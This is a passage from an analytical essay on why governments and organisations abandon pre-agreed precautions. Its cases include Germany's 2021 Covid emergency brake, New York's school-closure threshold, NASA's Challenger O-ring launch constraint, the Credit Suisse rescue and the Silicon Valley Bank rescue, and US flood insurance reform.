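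The people who pay for a precaution are also easier to organise than the people it protects. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the best-known version of this argument. Suppose that closing 1,000 shops costs each owner 20,000 and saves each of 10 million residents 5. The closure costs 20 million in total and saves 50 million, but each owner has a strong reason to lobby against it and each resident has little reason to defend it, so politicians hear mostly from the owners. Protests by American homeowners facing higher flood-insurance premiums led Congress to repeal key parts of its own reform within two years.

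Turnover in office can make a patient person behave as though they had a strong present bias. Consider a minister who cares about results only while in office, and whose party has an even chance of holding office at any later date. Burdens today count in full, and everything later counts for half. This is equivalent to present bias with a β of 0.5, far below the 0.9 in the student experiment. The minister will sign a promise to act next year, because the burden and the benefit both count for half, and then break it if still in office next year, when the burden counts in full.

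New leaders may also want to outdo their predecessors. *The Risk of Ever-Growing Disaster Relief Expectations* (Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise, 2011) argues that a new American administration gets the most credit if it pays more relief than earlier administrations did for similar disasters. Federal aid covered about 23 percent of the losses from Hurricane Hugo in 1989 and 69 percent of those from Hurricane Ike in 2008. The rise was far from steady, and the average over 57 catastrophes was 33 percent. In their model, a cap on relief would save the government money in the long run, but it becomes harder to introduce the longer administrations wait.

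### When governments do invest

Even so, governments sometimes impose costs now for the sake of benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied how Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States had made pension policy, and identified three conditions for such investments:

- Leaders need enough electoral safety to impose a cost without expecting to lose office over it.
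- They have to believe that the investment will pay off for society, which is hard to establish when its effects are distant and complex.
- They need institutions strong enough to stop organised groups from blocking the cost or shifting it onto someone else.

Canada met these conditions fairly well in the late 1990s, when it raised pension contributions from below 6 percent of covered earnings to 9.9 percent over several years. The governing party faced a divided opposition. Official actuaries had warned that the pension fund would otherwise run out by 2015. The reform also needed the consent of most provinces, so politicians from several parties shared the blame.

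American legislators' behaviour after hurricanes fits the condition about electoral safety. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* (Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, 2019) found that the representatives who took up climate policy after a hurricane were mainly those with safe districts, more experience or strong environmental records. The change in their agenda lasted and was associated with a loss of votes at the following elections.

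A pre-agreed emergency measure has to meet Jacobs's conditions when it is triggered, which may be years after it was signed. A government that was politically secure when it signed may by then have a majority of only two seats.

### Managers and the next quarter

Company executives answer to investors, who may judge them every three months. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. About 80 percent of those surveyed said that if their company was about to miss an earnings target, they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55 percent said they would delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. In answer to a separate question, 78 percent said they would give up some long-term value for smoother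 earnings, including 52 percent who would accept only a small sacrifice and 2 percent who would accept a large one.

These are statements about what executives would do, and most of the sacrifices are small. They also don't show that the executives are impatient by temperament. Many interviewees thought investors read a missed target as a sign of deeper trouble. Even a perfectly patient manager has a reason to protect this quarter's figures if they expect the share price to fall after a missed target. In the inequality, that pressure raises C, the cost of acting, but does not change w.

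Some evidence suggests that the pressure affects real investment. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) found that listed American companies invested less than similar private ones and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news.

In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism has done much damage. Critics had accused American companies of it since about 1980. If they were right, he argues, decades of neglected investment should have led to poor profits by then, but profits were near record highs. Venture capital funds should also have earned exceptional returns, because they could have funded the long-term projects that big companies neglected, but in recent years they mostly had not.

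This is a good argument against the claim that companies routinely ruin their own futures, but it is weaker when applied to emergency commitments. A company can report excellent profits for decades while neglecting a precaution against a disaster that hasn't happened yet, and its profits may never reflect harm to outsiders. If it halts a product, the loss will appear in its next accounts, but no accounts will record the harm it prevented.

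### Three causes that look alike

Leaders may abandon a measure because they are impatient, because a new decision-maker has taken over, or because they honestly doubt the danger. In the earlier example, with a harm of 40 and a cost of 10, the leader kept the promise when giving future harm a weight of 0.5 and broke it at 0.2. A leader's own weight may fall to 0.2 by the time the measure is due, or a successor may take over whose weight was always 0.2. The promise also fails if the original leader still has a weight of 0.5 but now thinks the disaster is only 40 percent as likely as before, which cuts the expected harm to 16 and its weighted value to 8, less than the cost. Any of these leaders can publicly say that the danger no longer justifies the cost.

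One way to detect present bias is to propose the same measure for a later date. A present-biased leader who refuses to close factories tomorrow may agree to a binding order that closes them next year, whereas a leader who doubts the danger should refuse both. The test works only if the leader expects to be in office next year. Otherwise, the leader may agree only because a successor will have to carry out the order.

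If turnover is the cause, promises should break soon after a handover or when a leader is about to leave, and they should hold better where leaders facing the same warnings expect to stay. Asking the person who signed the promise whether they still support it is less informative, because former leaders usually do and lose nothing by it.

Honest doubt about a danger, like the German retailers' claim about infections, needs support from people with no stake in the answer. A leader who really thinks the danger has shrunk should be willing to drop cheap precautions against it and welcome better tests. If the doubt disappears when someone else offers to pay for the measure, it was probably about the price. People can talk themselves into a convenient belief and hold it sincerely, so a leader's sincerity is weak evidence that the doubt is well founded. It helps far more if whoever made the promise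 wrote down, when signing it, how likely they thought the danger was and what evidence would change their mind.

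## Emergency thresholds that were crossed: Covid closures and the space shuttle

Germany's emergency brake was part of its reopening plan. From 8 March 2021, states could open museums and let shops take customers by appointment wherever weekly infections were below 100 per 100,000 inhabitants and not rising. If infections stayed above 100 for three days, the rules in force until 7 March would return on the second working day after that, and members of a household could again meet only one person from outside it.

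The leaders set exact numbers but left other parts of the commitment open. The text of the agreement, the Bundesregierung's *Videoschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021), applies the brake to "a state or region" without specifying who chooses between the two, and it contains no separate rule for ending the closures. Some leaders qualified their promise as they made it. Lower Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt stated in a note that they took the reopening steps as an "orientation framework" and would apply them in light of court rulings and the supply of tests. Thuringia objected to relying on infection counts alone and wanted to consider vaccinations and intensive-care beds too.

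### Who applied the German brake

By 19 March, Hamburg had spent three days above 100. Its mayor, Peter Tschentscher, announced that day that the city would reverse its reopening from the Saturday, as DW's *Coronavirus* (2021) reported. Some shops therefore closed again after only a few days. Hamburg kept non-essential shops closed for the next month and added a night curfew in early April.

Other states were less strict. Berlin, among others, kept shops open under the test option, according to The Local's *Is Hamburg proof that an 'emergency brake' can get Covid-19 cases down?*. On 18 March, Brandenburg's health minister called on districts above 100 to tighten their rules at once, but the state did not add a night curfew for those districts until 19 April, as the Staatskanzlei Brandenburg's *Coronavirus* (2021) shows. Saarland instead decided to reopen sports and entertainment venues after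 Easter.

The leaders met again on 22 March and agreed that the states had to apply the brake consistently. Chancellor Angela Merkel said exponential growth was now far clearer than anyone could have predicted on 3 March, and that the brake alone would not stop it, according to the Bundesregierung's *Meeting between Federal Chancellor Merkel and the Heads of Government* (2021). Yet the same decision let states run pilot projects that reopened parts of public life to people with negative tests. The leaders also announced a five-day shutdown over Easter, which Merkel withdrew two days later.

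On 28 March Merkel complained on television that the brake was "not respected everywhere". She warned that the federal government might change the law if the states did not act soon (DW, *German states must do more to fight virus, Merkel says*, 2021).

On 7 April, just over half of Germany's districts (211 of 412) were above 100, according to the *Faktenblatt Corona* (2021), a fact sheet from the DStGB, the German association of towns and municipalities. Five days later the DStGB listed 305, but its categories add up to 413 districts, one too many, so the true figure may be 304. Part of this rise is probably not real, because Easter Sunday fell on 4 April and fewer people take tests or report results over a holiday, so the 7 April count was almost certainly too low. A district could also have dropped below 100 over Easter, and avoided the three-day trigger, only because its laboratories were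 closed.

### Why the states held back

A state leader who closed the shops would face angry shopkeepers at home, while some of the benefit would go to neighbouring states. If those states stayed open, residents could also shop across the border and bring the virus back. The March agreement provided for this problem and instructed districts to make arrangements with neighbours that had more infections. In the inequality from the second section, each state bore its own C, its s was well below 1, and P was zero because the agreement set no penalty.

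On 3 March, the leaders had already discussed what became the states' best defence, that rapid tests had made shopping safer. In their agreement, they described the coming supply of rapid tests as one of two factors that had clearly changed the pandemic, and they treated testing as a way to reopen at higher infection rates. Yet they set the brake to close shops at 100, even to customers who had tested negative. In the following weeks, they learned mostly that the virus was spreading faster than they had expected, which was a reason to apply the brake sooner.

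So Berlin's test option looks like reneging, at least until 22 March, when the leaders allowed pilot projects, though only in selected regions. Lower Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt are harder to accuse, because they had said openly that they did not regard the reopening rules as strictly binding. But this meant the leaders had announced a firmer promise than some of them had made.

### The federal law

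The federal government said it was taking the decision away from the states in April because they were interpreting the agreed measures differently, which left a gap in protection (Bundesgesundheitsministerium, *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zum Schutz der Bevölkerung bei einer epidemischen Lage*, 2021). Its draft law kept the trigger but specified that the count would be a daily figure from the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency. It also added a curfew from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m.

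Politicians still fought over the content. After the liberal Free Democrats threatened to sue over the curfew, the governing parties moved its start to 10 p.m. and let people walk or jog alone until midnight. They also made the rule for schools stricter, requiring classes to move online at an infection rate of 165 instead of 200.

The restrictions took effect on 24 April, more than seven weeks after the original agreement. Medical Xpress' *Germany pulls virus 'emergency brake' but not all on board* (2021) reported that the national rate was by then about 164 and that eight states were above 165. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Zur bundesweit verbindlichen Notbremse* explains that the measures applied without any state having to issue an order. The law set fines for people who broke the curfew or opened a shop, but it did not punish state leaders who failed to act. The Federal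 Constitutional Court upheld the main restrictions in November 2021, months after they had expired.

### What the federal brake did to infections

Infections fell quickly after 24 April. Schuppert, Polotzek and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of extended shutdown measures during the ´Bundesnotbremse´*, compared daily growth in the sixteen states over three periods: late March, the four weeks around Easter, and the three weeks after the law took effect. In the second period, growth slowed more in states with strict contact rules than in states with moderate ones. In the third, infections fell steeply and at a similar rate in both groups. Only Hamburg's trend did not change significantly when the law took effect, which is what one would expect if the rules worked, since Hamburg already had most of them.

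Other researchers doubted that the law had reversed the rise in infections. Günther, Schlichting and colleagues (2021), in *CODAG Bericht Nr. 14*, examined intensive care admissions, which depend much less than case counts on how many people take a test, and found that they had stabilised in several states since late March or early April. The law could not have caused that directly, because it was not yet in force and patients usually reach intensive care some time after infection. They also estimated that people who fell ill on 15 April infected on average one other person each, so the epidemic had already stopped growing. Berger, Gauß and colleagues (2021), from the same Munich group, later found in *CODAG Bericht Nr. 16* that the rate of transmission had been falling since mid-April.

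The evidence for the disputed curfew is also weak, but the best-known negative result doesn't rule out a substantial effect. *Measuring the effect of COVID-19-related night curfews in a bundled intervention* (de Haas, Götz and Heim, 2022) studied the previous winter in the state of Hesse, where 15 of the 26 counties had a curfew at some point and the others had otherwise similar rules. It found no significant effect on the growth of infections, but its method could detect only reductions in daily growth of about 1.5 percentage points or more. A curfew that lowered daily growth by 1.4 points would have gone undetected, even though over 28 days, the average length of a curfew there, it would have left infections about a third lower than otherwise.

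Hamburg's figures are also only modest evidence for the original brake. The city closed its shops on 20 March, when its rate was a little over 100, and the rate still climbed to around 164 before the curfew began. It then fell to 112.8 by 21 April, when the national rate was 160.1. The federal law most likely sped up and evened out a decline that had already begun, with help from vaccination, the Easter holidays and people's own caution. Closing the shops at 100, as the states had promised, would probably have slowed the wave without stopping it.

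The count behind the trigger was also flawed because it rose when schools tested more pupils. In mid-April, Bavaria reopened schools in districts below 100 and required pupils there to take two tests a week. Günther and colleagues compared 24 of these districts with 36 where schools stayed closed. Where testing began, reported infections rose to about four times the expected number among children aged 5 to 11, and about twice the expected number among those aged 12 to 20. The children had caught the virus during the holidays, and the tests detected it. A district could therefore open its schools, find more infections, cross 100 and have to close the schools again. Closing them would end the testing and lower the count, whether or not the virus was spreading less.

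### New York's 3 percent rule

New York City's mayor, Bill de Blasio, did close the city's public schools at the threshold he had promised. On 31 July 2020, he announced that every public school building would close if 3 percent of the city's coronavirus tests came back positive, averaged over seven days. He ran the school system, so he would both announce that the threshold had been crossed and order the closure. New York State would have let schools stay open until the rate reached 9 percent. The mayor's lower threshold helped reassure teachers, whose union was threatening to strike, and the buildings opened in stages from 21 September.

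The average reached 3 percent on 18 November. De Blasio closed school buildings starting the next day, and about 300,000 children who had been attending in person had to learn from home. He had set no condition for reopening.

Parents protested at once, and they had some good arguments. Restaurants were still serving customers indoors and gyms were open, because the governor, Andrew Cuomo, made those decisions. The state counted tests differently, and on its figures the city's average was only about 2.5 percent. The city's random testing had also found very little infection in schools. The first results, published in October, showed 18 infections among 10,676 pupils and staff.

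On 29 November, eleven days after ordering the closure, de Blasio dropped the 3 percent rule. The city's average had by then risen to 3.9 percent. Elementary schools reopened from 7 December and now had to test a fifth of the people in each building every week. The city would close individual classrooms or buildings where it found cases. Middle schools stayed closed until late February and high schools until late March. By early January the city's average was about 9 percent, and elementary schools were still open.

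Later evidence supported the decision to reopen. Jay Varma and colleagues' *COVID-19 Infections Among Students and Staff in New York City Public Schools* (2021) covered October to December 2020. Infection was no more common in schools than in the surrounding city, and of 36,423 people in close contact with a case at school, 191, or 0.5 percent, later tested positive. The true number was probably higher, since some infected contacts will not have been tested. Varma was also the mayor's senior adviser on public health, so he was not a disinterested judge. But Berger and colleagues found something similar in Bavaria, where health offices traced only about 1 percent of schoolchildren's reported infections to outbreaks at school. Both places had masks, small classes or regular tests, so neither result shows that an ordinary crowded school would have been safe.

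Better evidence on schools could not fix one weakness of the 3 percent rule, which was that the share of positive tests depends on who gets tested. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 tests, or 2 percent, are positive. If 20,000 healthy people stop getting tested, the same 1,000 infections make up 3.3 percent of the remaining tests, and the schools close although nobody else has fallen ill. A mayor who wanted to keep schools open could urge healthy people to get tested. The rate also covered the whole city, while the decision was only about schools.

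There are arguments both ways on whether de Blasio reneged. He changed the rule openly, but only once it had begun to hurt children and working parents, a harm that was easy to foresee in July. Little new evidence about schools can have arrived in those eleven days. However, since July the city had learned a lot about how much the virus spread in New York classrooms with masks and distancing, which nobody had known then. The teachers' union, to whom the promise mattered most, accepted the reopening in return for more testing. A promiser has a much better defence if the people relying on the promise agree to replace it than if it simply stops complying.

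On balance, de Blasio's change to the rule was a reasonable correction that reflected learning, but it came so late that it looked like a broken promise. He had good reason to revise the rule in October, when the first test results came in and the average was still below 3 percent. Changing it then would have spared families a sudden closure and made it easier to believe that he was responding to evidence and not to pressure.

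### The shuttle's launch constraint

NASA's managers had far more technical information about the space shuttle than either government had about the virus, and the rule they set aside was an internal one. Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two booster rockets in segments, and at each joint a pair of rubber rings, called O-rings, kept hot gas from escaping. The engineers had designed the joints so that gas would never damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, they found that it had eroded one. More damage followed on later flights. In December 1982, NASA stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, which meant that the failure of a single ring could destroy the shuttle. It then waived its requirement for a backup and kept flying.

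After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that gas had burned through the first ring in one of the joints and begun to erode the second. In response, the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA responsible for the boosters, placed a launch constraint that July on all flights from the next one on. A launch constraint marks a safety problem serious enough to justify not launching. It was supposed to remain until engineers had dealt with the problem.

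But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, could waive the constraint for individual flights. He waived it for six flights in a row, and then for Challenger. His superiors expected the boosters to be ready on time. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, planned fifteen for 1986, and wanted to reach twenty-four a year by 1990.

Each waiver had a technical justification. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than any had yet lost and still hold, and each safe return seemed to confirm this. Managers had spoken of a safety factor of three because a ring had eroded only a third of the way through. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, rejected this reasoning. He argued that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong which the engineers did not understand.

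Safe flights were also much weaker evidence than they seemed, so a manager who waived the constraint and saw the crew return had learned very little about whether the danger was real. If the joints destroyed an average of one shuttle in every 25 flights, the chance of six safe flights in a row would still be 0.96⁶, or about 78 percent. The chance of 24 in a row, the number the shuttle had completed before Challenger's last flight, would be about 38 percent.

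### The night before the launch

Challenger was due to launch on 28 January 1986, after an unusually cold night in Florida. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that cold rubber might not seal the joints in time. They recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The rings from that flight had been among the most badly affected.

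Managers at Marshall attacked the recommendation. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April, and objected that the company was trying to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The engineers' evidence also had gaps. One flight had a leak past a ring in warm weather, and the engineers could not quantify the added risk.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. The engineers Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson continued to argue against launching. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, voted to launch, without giving the engineers a vote. They had no new measurements and had only reinterpreted the existing ones. The company sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds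 after liftoff the next morning, and all seven people aboard died.

Neither side had presented the most useful data, which compared flights with and without ring damage. The engineers had concentrated on the flights with damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission under William Rogers later added the flights without damage. Rings had been damaged on all 4 flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 launched at 66°F or above. The air temperature was 36°F (2°C) when Challenger took off.

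### Two explanations of the waivers

The Rogers Commission (1986) blamed flawed decision-making. It found that Marshall had waived the launch constraint at the expense of safety. It also found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint, its six waivers, or the objections engineers had raised the night before. In the Commission's view, Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging to please a major customer.

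The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same records for nine years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she reaches the more uncomfortable conclusion that nobody at Marshall knowingly gambled with the crew's lives and that the managers mostly followed NASA's rules. People at Marshall understood a launch constraint as an order to review the problem before every flight, so lifting it after a review was normal procedure. Thiokol's own engineers had repeatedly supported flying with the damaged rings. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. A group finds something outside its standards, studies it, judges it acceptable, and then starts from that judgement when it finds something slightly worse.

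The two accounts attribute the failure to different terms of the inequality. On the Commission's account, the managers gave in to the cost of delay because C was high and nobody above them was watching closely enough to impose a P. On Vaughan's, H had shrunk in their minds because they had come to think a disaster very unlikely, so they did not see themselves as reneging on anything. She also argues that years of pressure to fly had shaped what NASA's staff regarded as a reasonable amount of evidence, so no manager had to choose consciously between safety and the timetable.

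Vaughan's account explains the six waivers better. Experienced people supported them in meeting after meeting, and the Commission itself concluded that NASA headquarters had learned enough from a briefing in August 1985 to require a repair before the next flight. Headquarters let the flights continue, so it is hard to blame the waivers on a few managers at Marshall who kept a secret.

The Commission is more convincing about the night before the launch. Vaughan points out that Marshall's managers always demanded numbers, and that one of them said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. But contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, and Lund told the Commission that this time Thiokol had to prove it was unsafe. Thiokol changed its advice in half an hour, without new data and over the objections of its specialists, so it was probably responding to its customer's displeasure.

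### Where each rule broke

| | Germany, March 2021 | New York, November 2020 | Shuttle, from July 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 100 weekly infections per 100,000 for three days | 3 percent of city tests positive over seven days | Gas burned through one ring and reached the second |
| Who declared it | Each state, from official counts | The mayor | Marshall |
| Promised action | Reverse the reopening | Close all public school buildings | Do not launch |
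| Way out | No separate rule | None set in advance | A repair, or a waiver for each flight |
| What failed | States softened or skipped the action | The measure said little about schools | The manager responsible for the schedule granted the waivers |

Germany's trigger made it clear to everyone that it was time to act, but the leaders who had to act would bear the burden and could expect a neighbour to undo part of the benefit. A measure that starts automatically avoids this problem, and the federal law was an attempt to create one.

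Automatic closure would have been a poor remedy in New York. The city's average test positivity rate stayed above 3 percent well into the spring of 2021, so a rule that nobody could change would have kept young children at home for months based on a citywide rate that was a poor guide to conditions in their classrooms. Before the threshold was reached, the mayor needed a measure of infection inside the schools and a date for reviewing it.

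NASA had a relevant measure of damage, which inspectors collected after almost every flight. Its rule failed because Mulloy could waive the launch constraint without penalty, while enforcing it would have stopped the whole programme. An independent safety office with the power to refuse a waiver might have helped in July 1985, when the damage was still shocking. To resist the same habit of treating each safe return as proof of safety by January 1986, its staff would have had to write down in July how much damage would make them stop.

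## Rescues that were ruled out in advance: banks and flood insurance

The German states and NASA's managers had promised to stop something, whereas a government that rules out a rescue promises to do nothing and let losses fall on the people who are supposed to bear them. As on the flood plain, only a penalty or a loss of reputation can make it keep that promise once the losses occur. Refusing a rescue hurts people within days, and they know they have been hurt and have strong reason to organise. The benefit is that others take fewer risks, but it comes over the following decades.

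### How a bail-in works

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and the panic that followed led governments to rescue many other banks with public money. They then looked for a way to let a large bank fail without a panic or a bailout. In 2011 the leaders of the G20 countries endorsed a standard from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The standard's main tool for the largest banks is the bail-in.

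Suppose a bank has assets of 100, financed by 80 of deposits, 12 of bonds and 8 of shareholders' money, and then loses 10. In a bail-in, the authorities wipe out the shareholders' 8 and cut the bonds by the other 2. They turn the remaining 10 of bonds into new shares, so the bondholders now own the bank. It has assets of 90, owes its depositors 80, and can open on Monday with 10 of capital.

A resolution plan sets out in advance how the authorities would carry out a bail-in over a weekend and what they would need from foreign regulators. A 2015 Financial Stability Board standard requires the largest banks to have issued enough loss-absorbing bonds for a bail-in to work.

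### Credit Suisse's last weekend

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, gave Credit Suisse, then the country's second-largest bank, full marks for resolution planning only months before the bank needed rescuing, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023).

In early October 2022, Credit Suisse's customers withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day (a franc was then worth about a dollar). The bank survived on its large stock of liquid assets while FINMA, the Swiss regulator, prepared for its failure. The FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes the preparations. FINMA valued the bank twice, drafted the legal order and worked through the details with British and American regulators. FINMA planned to wipe out the shareholders, convert all the bail-in bonds into shares and appoint new managers. Credit Suisse would have reopened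 with capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, roughly three times the usual level for a large bank.

The second run on Credit Suisse began in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed in California on the 10th, and on the 15th Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out investing more. Customers withdrew their money again, and the bank asked the Swiss National Bank for up to 50 billion francs. That evening the National Bank and FINMA announced that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements. By Sunday the 19th the bank was running out of cash, and FINMA judged that it could not survive on its own.

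On the Saturday, FINMA sent foreign regulators near-final documents for the bail-in. But the next day UBS, the largest Swiss bank, agreed to buy Credit Suisse, and the government used an emergency decree to stop either bank's shareholders from voting on the deal.

| | Bail-in plan | Merger |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lose everything | Receive 3 billion francs in UBS shares |
| Holders of the riskiest (AT1) bonds | Lose everything | Lose everything |
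| Holders of bail-in bonds | Become the new owners | Keep their bonds |
| Public lending | Up to 100 billion francs | Up to 200 billion francs |
| Government guarantee against losses | None | Up to 9 billion francs, after UBS had lost 5 billion |

Credit Suisse repaid the government-backed loans by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August, so taxpayers lost nothing on either. The bail-in would also have needed public lending, for which Switzerland had only a draft law. Since both routes required state support, the merger mainly changed who bore the losses.

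### Panic as a defence

Swiss officials argued that a bail-in might have spread the panic. Several American banks had just failed, and turning more than 50 billion francs of debt into shares could have frightened other banks' bondholders. They also doubted that a bail-in would save Credit Suisse, which was failing because customers no longer trusted it. Extra capital might not have brought them back, whereas UBS could reassure them by Monday morning. FINMA (2023) maintained that December that the authorities had achieved their goals of protecting creditors and financial stability.

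Converting the bonds into shares also carried some legal risk. American investors held a large part of the bonds, and US law treats such a conversion as a sale, which requires registration or an exemption. Staff at the US securities regulator thought a bank would struggle to compile the necessary disclosures over a weekend, but FINMA had prepared a method that it expected to comply with US law.

Others thought the danger of panic was smaller. In July 2023, four months after the rescue, the FSB's reviewers interviewed 13 large global investors, who said the market had mostly expected a bail-in and had seen Credit Suisse's troubles as specific to the bank. The Expert Group on Banking Stability, a Swiss panel, heard much the same from most of the foreign officials and private institutions it interviewed. The investors' account deserves some caution because they already knew that no wider crisis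 had followed, and because the FSB was judging a standard it had written itself. Foreign regulators also told the FSB that they had been ready to support a bail-in. Their view carries more weight because they would have had to deal with some of the fallout.

Whether an official carries out a bail-in depends heavily on the chance that it will set off a panic. Suppose a merger costs 20 for certain, while a bail-in costs nothing if it works and 500 if it sets off a panic. If the chance of panic is 10 percent, the bail-in costs 50 on average, 30 more than the merger. It may still be better for the country if it would make banks and their lenders more careful and that is worth 40 over the following decades. But an official who gives those decades half weight values that benefit at only 20 and arranges the merger. If the chance of panic is 3 percent, the bail-in costs 15 on average, and even that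 official should prefer it.

The authorities can partly defend themselves against the charge of reneging. FINMA regarded a bail-in as a last resort and told the FSB that it would have carried one out if the merger talks had failed. But when officials chose the plan, they could have considered most of what they learned that weekend, including the danger of acting in a nervous market. Large banks seldom fail in good markets, and the FSB's standard already expected authorities to assess their plans under bad market conditions.

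### The write-off in court

The rescue did impose losses on holders of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a risky kind of debt that a bank can write off in a crisis. FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of its AT1 bonds, with a face value of about 16.5 billion francs, even though shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received 3 billion. About 3,000 complainants appealed against the order in court.

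In October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court overturned the order. According to its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025), the contracts allowed a write-off only after a defined event, which had not happened. Credit Suisse still had enough capital, and the public support had only helped it pay its customers on time. The National Bank and FINMA had themselves vouched for the bank's capital on 15 March, when they were trying to calm customers. The court also found that the emergency provision behind the order, which the government had added on the day of the merger, was unconstitutional.

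FINMA and UBS appealed. According to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, the Federal Supreme Court suspended the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless until the court decides. The appeal was still pending in October 2026.

The Swiss state has done better in other cases. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders seeking about $370 million, because Switzerland was immune when acting as a regulator (Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*). The Swiss Supreme Court has also dismissed a claim for damages against the state and upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, according to Feller and Frey's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026).

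The Supreme Court also let the finance ministry cancel bonuses. Members of Credit Suisse's executive board lost all of theirs, managers one level down lost half, and those below them lost a quarter. The judges reasoned that bankers would still profit from state aid if the payments were only postponed, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*. A government can impose this kind of penalty during a rescue without frightening depositors, so it is a more credible threat than letting the bank fail.

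### Silicon Valley Bank's depositors

American officials at first left uninsured depositors exposed to losses. Silicon Valley Bank served mostly technology companies and their investors, and many of them held far more than the $250,000 that US deposit insurance covers. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew over $40 billion, and they were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) protected the insured deposits in full. For uninsured deposits, it offered a first payment within a week and a certificate for the remainder, whose value would depend on how much the bank's assets sold for.

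The FDIC abandoned this arrangement after two days. US law normally requires it to choose the method for handling a failed bank that costs its insurance fund least. A systemic-risk exception lets it spend more if the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy. Using the exception requires the approval of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. On Sunday 12 March, all three agreed to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed that day. They feared that uninsured depositors would otherwise pull their money out of similar banks on Monday.

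The FDIC estimated that covering the uninsured deposits cost $15.8 billion, including $14.2 billion for Silicon Valley Bank. Other banks must by law repay this through a special charge. Shareholders lost their investments and bondholders took losses, so the government kept a good part of its promise. But covering the uninsured deposits was unfair to businesses that had gone to the trouble of spreading their money across several banks, and the FSB warns that depositors at a smaller bank might not get the same treatment.

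Customers who were certain of a rescue would have had little reason to join the run, so many of them must have taken the limit on insurance seriously. Making promises not to rescue depositors more believable can therefore backfire, because uninsured depositors who expect no rescue leave sooner and bring on the wider panic that makes officials give in.

### What lenders expected

Borrowing costs give a broader measure of whether lenders expect governments to save large banks. If they do, they should charge those banks less than equally risky small ones. In its *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014, the International Monetary Fund estimated that this advantage was worth up to $70 billion a year to large American banks in 2011–12, and up to $300 billion to those in the euro area. Both figures are the top of a wide range, but they suggest that many lenders still expected rescues after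 the first reforms.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in July 2014 on 42 statistical models of what American banks paid on their bonds. In every model, larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009. In more than half, they paid more than smaller banks from 2011 to 2013, which may be a sign that the reforms worked. But most of the models also predicted that larger banks would have borrowed more cheaply again if credit risk had returned to its crisis level. Lenders may therefore have believed in calm years that the government would not rescue large banks, but doubted that it would keep that promise in another crisis.

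Later evidence is more favourable to the reforms. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, the economists Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu estimated that the chance of a rescue implied by market prices had fallen a great deal since Lehman's bankruptcy. The 13 investors' statements that the market had expected a bail-in at Credit Suisse also suggest that investors had come to see rescues as less likely. The bank's AT1 bonds were worth only about 5 billion francs on the Friday before the merger, under a third of their face value, but this is weak evidence that investors expected a bail-in, because those bonds were also likely to lose value in a rescue. If investors had come to believe in bail-ins by 2023, the merger gave them a reason to doubt that governments would carry them out.

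### Flood insurance at its true price

The US government has sold flood insurance since 1969, because private insurers had left the market after the Mississippi floods of 1927. It charged people who already lived in flood-prone areas much less than their risk warranted. In 1966, a task force under the geographer Gilbert White had warned that premiums that didn't match the risk would encourage building on flood plains. By 2012 the programme had more than 5.5 million policies, and it had been deep in debt since Hurricane Katrina.

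In July 2012 Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Act, which was supposed to raise many flood insurance premiums to reflect the true risk within five years. The increases applied to second homes, houses that had flooded repeatedly and houses with new owners. *Troubled Waters* (Knowles and Kunreuther 2014) calls the act a decisive step toward managing flood risk properly. The act also funded better maps and ordered a study of how to help people who could not afford the new rates, but the higher bills started to arrive before any such help existed.

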